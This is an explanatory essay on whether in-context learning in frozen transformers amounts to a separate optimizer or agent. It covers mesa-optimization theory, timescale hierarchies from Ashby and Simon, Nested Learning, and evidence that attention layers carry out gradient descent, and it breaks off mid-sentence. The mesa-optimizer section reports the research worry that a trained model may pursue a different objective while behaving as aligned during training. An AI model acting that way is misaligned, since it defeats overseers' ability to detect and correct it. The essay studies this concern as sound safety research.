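# In-context learning with frozen weights: does a faster timescale make a separate agent?

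## Frozen weights, in-context learning and learned optimizers

In-context learning occurs when a trained neural network gets better at a task as it reads examples of that task, with no change to the network itself. The best-known case is large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a user pastes in a few solved problems, the model will often give a better answer to the next one, but the improvement is lost once those examples are removed from its input.

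Training is an optimization process in which an algorithm gradually adjusts the network until its errors on a very large body of data are small. If the finished network then improves by some procedure of its own, it may contain a second optimizer that nobody designed, with an objective nobody chose. This possibility gives AI safety researchers a particular reason to care about in-context learning. Training and in-context learning also run at very different speeds, and one proposal would use such differences to tell the agents in a system apart. Whether in-context learning supports that proposal depends on what a network does when it adapts, which in turn depends on how it computes.

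### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Jurafsky and Martin still describe it as the standard architecture in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). A transformer takes in text, called the context, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next.

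A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes from each input. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights. It represents each token as a list of 12,288 activations and revises these lists in each of its 96 layers.

A layer first moves information between tokens, by a mechanism called attention. Write $e_t$ for the list of activations at position $t$. The layer multiplies $e_t$ by a matrix of weights to get a query, $q_t = W_q e_t$. It multiplies the list at each position $s$ up to $t$ by two other matrices to get a key, $k_s = W_k e_s$, and a value, $v_s = W_v e_s$. Then it compares the query with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

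$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + P\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(k_s \cdot q_t)}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(k_r \cdot q_t)}$$

$P$ is another weight matrix, and the formula omits a scaling constant. Each layer of GPT-3 runs 96 of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. After attention, a small feed-forward network revises the list at each position separately. The coefficients $a_{ts}$ are usually called "attention weights", which is misleading because they are activations that the model computes afresh for every input.

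A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, the software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again for the next token. GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once.

Freezing a model's weights means no longer changing them, as developers normally do before they release a model. This fixes the model's policy, which is its mapping from contexts to next-token probabilities, so the same context always gives the same probabilities. The activations and attention coefficients still vary with the context, so the influence of one word on another depends on the rest of the text. Activations from early in a text also stay available to every later position as keys and values, which gives a frozen model a working memory that lasts only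 as long as the context. Results from one call reach the next only if a person or program copies them into the new prompt, a limitation that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens to long-term memory loss.

### Learning from a prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave in-context learning its name and showed with GPT-3 how far it could go. The usual way to adapt a language model at the time was fine-tuning, in which developers go on training the weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and put the task into the prompt. One of their illustrations, which lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh reproduce, runs as follows in shortened form:

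```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

The model only has to predict what comes next, and the most plausible continuation is the French word for cheese. A prompt with several worked examples is "few-shot" (GPT-3's context typically fits 10 to 100), one with a single example is "one-shot", and one with only an instruction is "zero-shot".

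French is common on the internet, so it is a poor test of whether the examples teach the model anything. Brown and colleagues therefore invented tasks that GPT-3 was unlikely to have met. In one, they defined a made-up word and asked for a sentence containing it. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, the model wrote about getting one from an uncle and loving to play it at home. It can only have got the word's meaning from the context. In another set of tests, they garbled common English words in five ways and asked GPT-3 to restore them. It succeeded in the following percentages of cases.

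| Task | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Undo a rotation of the letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Solve an anagram, two letters at each end in place ("opoepnnt") | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Solve an anagram, one letter at each end in place ("criroptuon") | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Reverse a word ("stcejbo") | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

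The model has the same 175 billion weights in every column. Brown and colleagues concluded that it appears to learn these tasks at the time of use, since it can hardly do them without examples and such artificial exercises are unlikely to occur in its training data, though they could not confirm the latter with certainty. In the last row, a hundred examples of reversed words did not improve the model's performance, so what it does with examples is not a general-purpose learning procedure.

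Examples can also just show a model which task to do. LAMBADA is a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several in a fill-in-the-blank format. A language model cannot infer from the passage alone that the answer must be a single final word, so it spreads its probability over other continuations that are also good English. Several examples make the format clear. GPT-3 seems to have been able to do the task already and to have needed the examples to identify it.

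Brown and colleagues described training as an outer loop, in which the model acquires a broad set of skills, and in-context learning as an inner loop, which runs within the forward pass over each sequence. They meant these terms to be neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training, which later writers call task location. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still introduces the subject with the same two loops, but staying neutral has become harder. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that in-context learning goes beyond memorization of the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, still described the mechanisms behind it as "largely unknown".

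### Gradient descent

The outer loop is better understood because engineers write it, using gradient descent. The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on the training data, where $\theta$ is the list of all its weights. A language model's loss is high when it gave little probability to the token that came next. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and then repeats with fresh data. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ might predict $y$ as $wx$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - wx)^2$. If $x = 2$, $y = 6$ and $w$ starts at 0, the gradient is $-x(y - wx) = -12$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the weight moves to 1.2 and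 the prediction from 0 to 2.4. A second step brings the weight to 1.92 and the prediction to 3.84, and further steps bring the prediction closer to 6. GPT-3's training updated its weights this way over 300 billion tokens of text, and then the updates stopped.

### Optimizers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), published a year before GPT-3, supplied terms for asking whether a trained network is itself an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. It is called the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective.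 A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is also an optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the mesa-objective.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this way of defining optimization "very mechanistic". It depends on what happens inside the system, not on how well the system performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search was done by the person who designed it, not by the cap. On this view, most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, because training has optimized them to make few errors but they optimize nothing themselves. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that itself runs an optimization process. They warn against taking the term to mean a subagent that has emerged inside the network, which is an important distinction for any discussion of separate agents.

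The two objectives can differ because programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever internal objective produces good scores on the training data, and more than one may do so. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes for a reward when it reaches a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, and training cannot select between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will still navigate competently, but to the red objects instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of closing this gap between the objectives inner alignment. They worried most about an extreme case in which a capable model with a different objective learns to behave during training as if it shared the base objective.

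They offer biological evolution only as an analogy. Evolution selects organisms for reproductive fitness, but in humans it produced brains that pursue their own aims, so people can decide not to have children.

None of this matters unless training does produce mesa-optimizers, and for that the authors have a toy model. Suppose that training can spend a total amount $P$ of optimization on a model that will face $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a policy of its own. Building a model that can do an amount $x$ of searching for itself costs $f(x)$. Training spreads the remainder over all the situations, whereas the model can direct its own search entirely at the situation in front of it. The optimization that each situation receives is then

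$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and search by the model becomes more advantageous. Training text from the whole web is very diverse, so the argument, if sound, should apply to language models. But developers in 2019 used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which, according to the paper, favours a bundle of well-tuned heuristics over search. The paper also suggests that search would be favoured by being able to store and recall intermediate results, which a transformer can do only through its context.

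Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative. They conceded that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. They also said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Their closest existing example of a mesa-optimizer was a network trained by reinforcement learning on many varied environments, which then learned to handle new ones without retraining. Its developers claimed that the network had learned a learning procedure. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, soon showed the same outward pattern.

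### One optimizer or two

The outward pattern leaves the matter open, because a system can improve without optimizing in the 2019 sense, and can optimize without pursuing goals in the world. A pocket calculator gives different answers to different sums without learning anything in between. A frozen transformer also applies one fixed policy throughout, and worked examples are part of the policy's input. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, grants that in-context learning does not explicitly encode the observations it is given, but argues that it still fits the mathematical definition of learning. If this is right, in-context learning counts as learning, but we still would not know whether the forward pass contains a search, or an objective for the search to serve.

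von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, hold that in small transformers it does contain something of the kind, namely gradient descent on a second set of parameters that exist only in the activations. If they are right, the formula for training has an echo inside the thing trained. The question is then what to make of a system in which the weights change slowly and stop, while the activations go on adapting to every new context. Are there two optimizers in it, gradient descent and another that gradient descent produced, or was there only ever one, which has finished its work and left behind a policy that makes good use of examples?

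## Dividing a learning system into levels by speed of change

One proposed way to count the optimizers in such a system is the timescale criterion, which assigns parts that adapt at clearly different speeds to different levels. "Level" can mean a convenient grouping of parts, an optimizer, or an agent with its own goals, and these meanings are easy to confuse. The criterion is much older than transformers.

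### Ashby's feedback loops and Simon's building

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked how a nervous system that works like a machine can learn, and why learning usually changes behaviour for the better. In one of his examples, a student looks down a compound microscope and finds the object too far to the right. To centre it, the student has to push the slide farther to the right, which reverses the usual relation between hand and eye. The student is clumsy at first but becomes coordinated after a few days.

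From moment to moment the hand corrects for what the eye sees, and over several days the way it corrects changes too. Ashby called a system with both kinds of adjustment "ultrastable". In his definition, given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, a reacting part and an environment act on each other through a primary feedback loop. A second loop, "working intermittently and at a much slower order of speed", runs from the environment to what Ashby calls step-mechanisms. A step-mechanism keeps its value while certain variables stay within limits and jumps to a new value when they go outside them. These values are parameters of the reacting part, so they determine how it responds to the environment. In lecture slides on Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) matches the two loops to two kinds of disturbance: frequent small impulses to the main variables and occasional step changes to the parameters.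 He adds that the mechanisms in real organisms remain to be specified.

Ashby compared the slow loop's process to natural selection, since unstable patterns of behaviour tend to destroy themselves and stable ones replace them. A slow process can therefore improve a fast one without determining which new value would be better, using a gradient, or ranking options against an objective.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) traced differences in speed to hierarchical structure. In many complex systems, the parts form groups, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Simon called these systems nearly decomposable. His example was an imaginary building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the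 cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. A cubicle's temperature moves towards that of the other cubicle in its room at 1 degree per hour for every degree of difference, and towards that of the facing cubicle next door at 0.01 degrees per hour for every degree of difference. A temperature difference within a room then halves about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve. Because the connection within a room is a hundred times stronger, differences there shrink about a hundred times faster.

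Simon concluded that each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. For example, once temperatures have evened out among the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building. He thought the pattern probably held in social systems too, and cited the general belief that executives plan further ahead the higher they rank in an organization.

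The slow quantity in Simon's account, a room's average temperature, summarizes the temperatures of its cubicles, whereas Ashby's slow parameters are separate mechanisms that control how the fast part behaves. A transformer's weights are closer to Ashby's parameters, because they determine the activations rather than average them. Neither account requires a level to have goals, and a room in Simon's building has none.

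### Why the slow part can be treated as constant

In symbols, let $x$ be the fast state of a system and $\theta$ its slow parameters:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x,\theta), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \varepsilon\, G(x,\theta), \qquad 0 < \varepsilon \ll 1$$

$F$ and $G$ are of similar size, so the small number $\varepsilon$ is roughly the ratio of the two speeds. If $G$ never exceeds some bound $M$, then over a period $T$ the parameters move by at most $\varepsilon M T$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $M = 1$ and $T = 100$, this limit is 0.0001. Replacing $\theta$ by its starting value therefore changes $F$ very little, and provided $F$ is smooth, the calculated path of $x$ stays close to the true one. The approximation becomes unreliable as $T$ approaches $1/\varepsilon$, because $\theta$ could have moved a long way by then.

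Sometimes the slow part also becomes easier to analyse. If $x$ settles to an equilibrium $x^*(\theta)$ whenever $\theta$ stands still, then $\theta$ follows approximately

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx \varepsilon\, G(x^*(\theta),\theta)$$

and one can ignore the details of how $x$ got there. This is the reason that Simon's building needs only one thermometer per room. If $x$ never settles, because new inputs keep arriving, the slow part responds to an average over what $x$ does. Training on batches works in this way, as each change to the weights averages the gradient over many pieces of text.

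Holding $\theta$ constant is hardly an approximation for a transformer. Even during training, the weights stay the same throughout a forward pass and change only between batches. Once developers freeze the model, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so researchers can study in-context learning as a function of the context alone. But this reasoning uses only the sizes of $F$ and $G$, so it also applies to systems that don't learn, such as heat in a building.

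Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the rates at which components $A$ and $B$ adapt, with $A$ the faster. Under the criterion, they belong to different levels if $f_B / f_A \le \varepsilon_0$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is a threshold well below 1 that the analyst fixes in advance. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a component and how to measure its rate of adaptation, and both choices are awkward for neural networks.

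### Update frequency in Nested Learning

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) explicitly choose how to divide a model into levels. They wanted to build models that keep learning after training, and they took the idea of sorting components by speed from brain waves. Neuroscientists associate slow waves, at 0.5 to 8 cycles per second, with memory consolidation, and fast gamma waves, at 30 to 150 cycles per second, with sensory information.

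Their Definition 2 takes one update step over one data point as the unit of time. The frequency $f_A$ of a component $A$ is the number of times it updates per unit of time. A component may be a set of weights, an attention block or a quantity that the training algorithm keeps for its own use. $A$ is faster than $B$, which they write $A \succ B$, in either of these cases:

- $f_A > f_B$;
- $f_A = f_B$, but computing $B$'s state at time $t$ requires $A$'s state at time $t$.

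If two components have equal frequencies, the tie-break rule may still order them. If it does not apply, they are independent of each other and share a level. The slowest components form the highest level.

Momentum shows how the tie-break works. Many training algorithms do not move the weights by the latest gradient alone. They keep a running total $m$ of recent gradients, called the momentum, and use that instead:

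$$m_{t+1} = \beta\, m_t + \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m_{t+1}$$

The decay $\beta$, often 0.9, makes older gradients count for less in the momentum. Suppose a developer trains a transformer with momentum on batches of one million tokens, and each token counts as one data point. Attention gains a new key and value at every token, so its frequency is 1. The weights and the momentum each change once per batch, so their frequency is one in a million. Training on 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3, would update each of them 300,000 times. Although their frequencies are equal, the formula for the new weights contains $m_{t+1}$, so the algorithm has to compute the new momentum first. Momentum therefore counts as faster than the weights and gets its own level, between attention and the weights.

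Behrouz and colleagues give more extreme figures for the transformer itself: infinity for attention and zero for the feed-forward blocks. The zero is simply the frequency of weights that no longer change. The query, key and value matrices are frozen as well, and the paper puts them on the same level as the feed-forward weights, so the infinity applies only to what attention computes from the context. It comes from treating attention as an optimization problem that the model solves outright. For a query $q$, the problem is to find the single output $M$ that lies closest to all the values, where each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches:

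$$M^* = \arg\min_{M} \sum_i s(k_i, q)\,\lVert v_i - M\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i s(k_i, q)\, v_i}{\sum_j s(k_j, q)}$$

With two values, 10 and 20, and match scores of 1 and 3, the answer is their weighted average, 17.5. When the match score $s(k,q)$ is $\exp(k \cdot q)$, this weighted average is the ordinary attention formula. The paper calls attention's frequency infinite because attention computes the answer directly from the whole context instead of approaching it in steps.

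In the worked example, however, attention had a frequency of 1 because the arrival of a new key and value counted as an update. Attention is faster than the weights under either way of counting updates, but the criterion needs a ratio of speeds, and that ratio depends on how updates are counted.

Nested Learning also departs from Simon on how large the difference between levels must be. Simon needed the connections between groups to be very weak, and remarked that the smaller one requires $\varepsilon$ to be, the fewer systems qualify. In Nested Learning, any difference in update frequency creates a new level, and the tie-break can create one even when the frequencies are equal. Behrouz and colleagues use this freedom in their "continuum memory system", a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. If one block updated every 16 tokens and the next every 32, they would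 be on separate levels, although neither would stay fixed long enough for an analyst to treat it as constant while studying the other.

The idea has some support as engineering. The team converted pretrained Llama 3 models so that their feed-forward blocks update at several speeds, then trained them on 15 billion more tokens. On three tests of learning to classify text into a growing number of categories, the converted models were more accurate than Llama 3 models that had the same further training but relied on in-context learning alone. These are the developers' own results, and they are evidence about how well a model takes in and retains information, not about how many optimizers or agents it contains.

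### The clocks in a deployed transformer

Nested Learning treats a transformer as a two-level system, but a model in use has at least four clocks, if a clock is anything that marks a regular cycle of change.

| Clock | One tick | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | One layer processes the input | The activations at each position | Until the next layer revises them, though keys and values remain |
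| Token | One forward pass adds a token to the text | The context, with its keys and values | Until the context ends |
| Conversation | One context ends and another begins | Everything the model had picked up from the context | Lost, unless a person or program copies it across |
| Training run | Developers train and release a new version | The weights | Until the next version |

A model with GPT-3's 96 layers takes 96,000 layer steps, 1,000 token steps and no training steps while it writes a reply of 1,000 tokens. With a threshold of one in fifty, layers, tokens and conversations would all belong to different levels. In-context learning does not fit well on any one of these levels, because the layers do the computing, the examples come in token by token, and the improvement lasts for a conversation. The criterion can separate the weights from everything faster, but it does not identify one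 fast part as the learner.

The tie-break makes the problem worse because, taken literally, it would put every attention block in a transformer on its own level. The blocks all update equally often, but computing the state of layer 11 for a given token requires the state of layer 10 for the same token. GPT-3 would then have 96 levels, not counting the weights. Behrouz and colleagues do not apply the rule this way when they count two levels.

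How often a component updates is also different from how long it retains information. Momentum and weights update equally often. But Behrouz and colleagues point out that with a decay of 0.9, roughly half of the momentum comes from the last six or seven gradients and 99% from the last forty or so. An early batch, by contrast, can still affect the weights at the end of training. In Simon's building, speed meant how quickly a disturbance dies away, and by that measure momentum is much faster than the weights, without any need for a tie-break. Behrouz and colleagues are also inconsistent about where momentum belongs. Their ordering rule makes it faster than the weights, but a later passage lists momentum terms among the lower-frequency levels.

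### What a difference in speed could show

People who appeal to timescales may be making any of three claims. The ordering claim is that we can rank the parts of a system by how fast they change. The optimizer claim is that a part that changes at a clearly different speed is itself an optimizer. The agent claim is that such a part is an agentic level, meaning that it pursues its own goals.

The ordering claim is fairly safe. An analyst may have to make some arbitrary decisions to get a ranking, as with counting attention's updates, but the ranking follows from them.

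Behrouz and colleagues go further than this, but their claim rests on a definition rather than a finding about speed. They define each level of a nested system as a set of optimization problems, each with an objective, a set of data and a range of permitted parameters (Definition 3). Gradient descent solves each problem, though they also allow direct solutions such as attention's. In this framework, every level therefore contains an optimizer, and even training becomes a case of in-context learning, with the whole training set as its context. The framework may be useful for designing models, but citing its levels as evidence that a transformer contains a second optimizer would be circular. Behrouz and colleagues also don't claim that their levels are agents.

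Testing the other two claims requires specifying whether speed is meant to be sufficient, necessary, or both. Speed is sufficient for an optimizer if every part that changes at a clearly different speed from the rest is an optimizer. It is necessary if all separate optimizers change at a clearly different speed from the rest. The same definitions apply to the agent claim, with "agent" in place of "optimizer".

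A difference in speed does not seem necessary for two agents to be separate, since two chess players who think for equally long are two agents working at the same speed. A defender of the criterion could reply that it covers only agents that arise inside a larger process, as a trained model arises from training, so the chess players are not a counterexample. For in-context learning, what matters is whether a difference in speed is sufficient, because the argument is that a known difference in speed implies a second optimizer. A single part that has its own speed but is not an optimizer would refute it.

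Momentum is a good candidate. Suppose the earlier one-weight model, which should predict 6 from an input of 2, is trained with the same learning rate of 0.1 but with momentum and a decay of 0.9. The first step takes the weight from 0 to 1.2, as before. The second takes it to 3, which gives the right prediction, 6. The gradient is now zero, but the momentum is still $-16.2$ after decay, so the third step moves the weight to 4.62 and the prediction to 9.24. Momentum has its own state and affects the outcome, and here it pushes the weight away from the minimum of the loss. The cause is a running total of old gradients, though someone who didn't know this could mistake the effect for a conflict of aims.

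Behrouz and colleagues would still call momentum an optimizer of a kind. With $\beta = 1$, its update is the solution of

$$m_{t+1} = \arg\min_{m}\; -\langle m, \nabla L(\theta_t)\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m - m_t\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A smaller $\beta$ adds a penalty on large values of $m$. The mathematics is correct, but it proves too little. Any rule that adds some amount $d$ to $m$ has the same form, with $d$ in place of the gradient. A turnstile that adds 1 to its counter for each visitor would then be doing gradient descent as well. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition requires a search and an explicit objective, but momentum does not search through anything, and its supposed objective appears only in the analyst's rewriting. So it has a level of its own in Nested Learning, and a much shorter memory than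 the weights, without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense, let alone an agent.

A cache is a simpler case. When a transformer writes text, the software usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. This store changes with every token while the weights stay fixed, but it only holds numbers for later use. An engineer can remove it and have the model recompute everything from the context at each step. The model will run more slowly, but its next-token probabilities will be the same apart from rounding errors. If the cache were an agent, one could therefore add or remove an agent without changing what the model writes.

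A thermostat is a harder case because it does seem to aim at something. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer. It may do this dozens of times a day, while the owner adjusts the dial only a few times a year. The room temperature and the state of the heater correspond to $x$, and the dial setting to $\theta$. The thermostat does not search among possible actions, so it is not an optimizer by the 2019 definition. Whether it has a goal depends on how much one requires of goals. On a very permissive account it does, because it corrects departures from the set temperature. If the owner glues the dial in place, the ratio of $\theta$'s speed to $x$'s falls to zero, but the thermostat regulates the room as before. Freezing a transformer's weights also reduces this ratio to zero, and it too leaves unchanged what the forward pass computes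 from a given context.

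## Gradient descent inside the forward pass of small transformers

A difference in speed cannot establish that a frozen transformer contains an optimizer, so the evidence has to come from what the forward pass computes. The clearest cases are models small enough for researchers to construct weights by hand that implement an algorithm, then compare them with the weights that training produces. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) does this for linear regression.

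### One attention layer as one gradient step

The task is to predict $y$ from $x$ after seeing $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. A linear model predicts $wx$, and its squared error on the examples is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

This is an in-context loss, since all the examples it refers to are in the context. The slope $w$ is not one of the transformer's weights. If it exists at all, it exists only during the forward pass. One gradient step of size $\eta$ from a starting slope $w_0$ gives a new slope $w_1$, whose prediction for a new input $x$ is

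$$w_1 x = w_0 x + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,(x_i x)$$

The sum on the right resembles attention. Each example contributes a value, namely the error that $w_0$ makes on it, and the product of $x_i$ and $x$ plays the part of the match between key and query. The difference is that ordinary attention exponentiates the matches and divides them by their total, an operation called softmax. Leaving it out gives linear attention:

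$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + P\sum_{s} v_s\,(k_s \cdot q_t)$$

Now let each example be a single token with two entries, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and let the query token hold the new input and a zero, $(x, 0)$. With $w_0 = 0$, the following matrices turn linear attention over the examples into gradient descent:

$$W_k = W_q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \eta \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

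The keys and queries contain only the input, and the values contain only the target with its sign reversed. The layer therefore subtracts $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i x_j = w_1 x_j$ from the second entry of every token $j$. This changes the query token's second entry from 0 to $-w_1 x$, and a final matrix reverses the sign to give the prediction. The construction also works when inputs and targets are vectors, and $w$ is then a matrix.

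Suppose the context contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the correct slope is 2, and the new input is 3. Starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the slope to $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0$ and predicts 3.0. The attention layer computes $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3)$, which is also 3.0. The layer never stores the slope, so the gradient descent is implicit.

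The layer also changes the examples' targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors left by a slope of 1. A second layer with the same matrices uses these errors as targets and adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 \times 3) = 1.5$ to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. This matches the second step of gradient descent, which raises the slope to 1.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to the correct answer, 6. A stack of layers can thus run several steps of gradient descent by rewriting the data instead of a model's parameters.

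Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues developed a more complicated construction in parallel, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2023). It needs a chain of layers, including feed-forward ones, for a single gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that it was not clear training would arrive at those weights. However, Akyürek and colleagues also examined trained models with probes, which are small models trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. From the later layers they recovered estimates of the regression weights and sums of products of inputs and targets, like the one in the example above. A model running a regression algorithm would need such quantities, but gradient descent is not the only algorithm that uses them.

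### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems. Each problem had ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one target, generated by a linear rule drawn at random for that problem. They never repeated a problem, so the layer could not succeed by memorizing rules. The base optimizer was a standard variant of gradient descent, and its loss was the error on the query alone. The training procedure did not specify that the layer should do regression by gradient steps.

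They then compared the trained layer with one step of real gradient descent on 10,000 new problems, after tuning the step size on a separate 10,000. The two had the same loss, and their individual predictions were almost identical. Two methods can agree on these inputs and still differ on others, so the researchers also measured how much each prediction changes when each input number changes. For a linear rule, these sensitivities are the rule's coefficients. After training, the cosine similarity between the two methods' sensitivities was close to 1, which means they pointed in nearly the same direction.

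The weights provide stronger evidence. Multiplying the key-query matrices by some number and dividing the value matrices by the same number leaves linear attention unchanged, so the researchers first corrected for this. The trained matrices then visibly matched the hand-written ones. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a third layer with the same loss as both, which would be unlikely if the original two layers worked differently.

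The match also held where both methods do badly, which makes it more likely that they work the same way. A step size tuned for inputs between −1 and 1 makes gradient descent overshoot on larger inputs, and the trained layer's loss rose along with gradient descent's. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, as if it were an update rule, it diverged quickly, and so did gradient descent with its one-step learning rate. After they shrank both updates by a quarter, both methods reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps.

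This is about as close as interpretability research gets to reading an algorithm off a network, but the limits of the architecture make the result less surprising. A single linear attention layer can only add up products of token entries, with fixed coefficients. It cannot divide, so it cannot adjust its step to the size of the inputs. Few useful regression methods fit within these limits, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that a gradient step is the best of them. Training may have produced gradient descent simply because the architecture allowed nothing better, so the behavior of deeper models is more informative.

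### Where plain gradient descent stops fitting

With two or more layers, the trained models did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. von Oswald and colleagues could describe them accurately only after adding a second operation, and they named the resulting algorithm GD++. While updating the targets, each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^{\top})\,x_j$$

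The columns of $X$ are the example inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a small number learned in training. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the shallow ones. The transformation helps by changing each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^{\top}$, which measures this steepness, to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$.

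For example, if the eigenvalues are 1 and 9 and $\gamma$ is 0.05, they become about 0.90 and 2.72, so the ratio between them falls from 9 to about 3. With the best fixed step size, each step of gradient descent leaves up to 80% of the error when the ratio is 9, and up to about 50% when it is 3. Each layer updates the targets using the old inputs, so the benefit only appears in the next layer. This is why plain gradient descent was enough for a single layer.

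The values of $\gamma$ in trained models vary with the data as this account predicts. More examples make the eigenvalues larger, and larger eigenvalues require a smaller $\gamma$. Two-layer models that used the same weights in both layers had a $\gamma$ of 0.179 with ten examples, 0.099 with 25, 0.056 with 50 and 0.029 with 100. The researchers also averaged these models' weights with those of a hand-written version of GD++ without harming performance.

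The evidence is weaker for five-layer models with separate weights in each layer. GD++ fits these models almost perfectly, but only when each layer has its own learning rate and $\gamma$, which makes ten adjustable numbers. Averaging the weights in the same way increased the loss, and the match worsened on inputs far outside the training range. The researchers attributed the failed averaging to the many ways of rescaling a deep model's weights. That may be right, but the evidence for the five-layer case is still mainly behavioural.

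### Softmax attention and kernels

Real transformers use softmax, which changes the result considerably. In the worked example, the matches between the query and the two examples are 3 and 6, which softmax turns into coefficients of about 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted average of the targets, 2 and 4, is then about 3.9, and no weighted average of them can reach the correct answer of 6. The matrix $P$ can scale the result, but only by the same factor for every query.

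von Oswald and colleagues duly found that one softmax attention operation could not match a step of gradient descent, and that its sensitivities agreed much less well. Two operations in parallel came considerably closer. When the matches are small, $\exp(a)$ is roughly $1 + a$, so softmax gives something like linear attention plus an unwanted constant, and a second operation can subtract the constant. The trained weights showed this kind of cancellation. The two-part layer still had difficulty reaching the loss of gradient descent, and adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations in standard transformers, also reduced performance and agreement.

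Another way to bring softmax into the theory is to have gradient descent act on features of the inputs. A feed-forward network can first convert each input $x$ into a list of features $m(x)$, and attention can then fit a linear rule to them. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, each with ten example points. The trained transformer's predictions closely resembled those of a feed-forward network whose last layer had received one gradient step on the examples. The context changed only the rule applied to the features.

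In this setting the input enters only through a similarity function, or kernel, $k(x_i, x) = m(x_i) \cdot m(x)$. One gradient step from zero predicts

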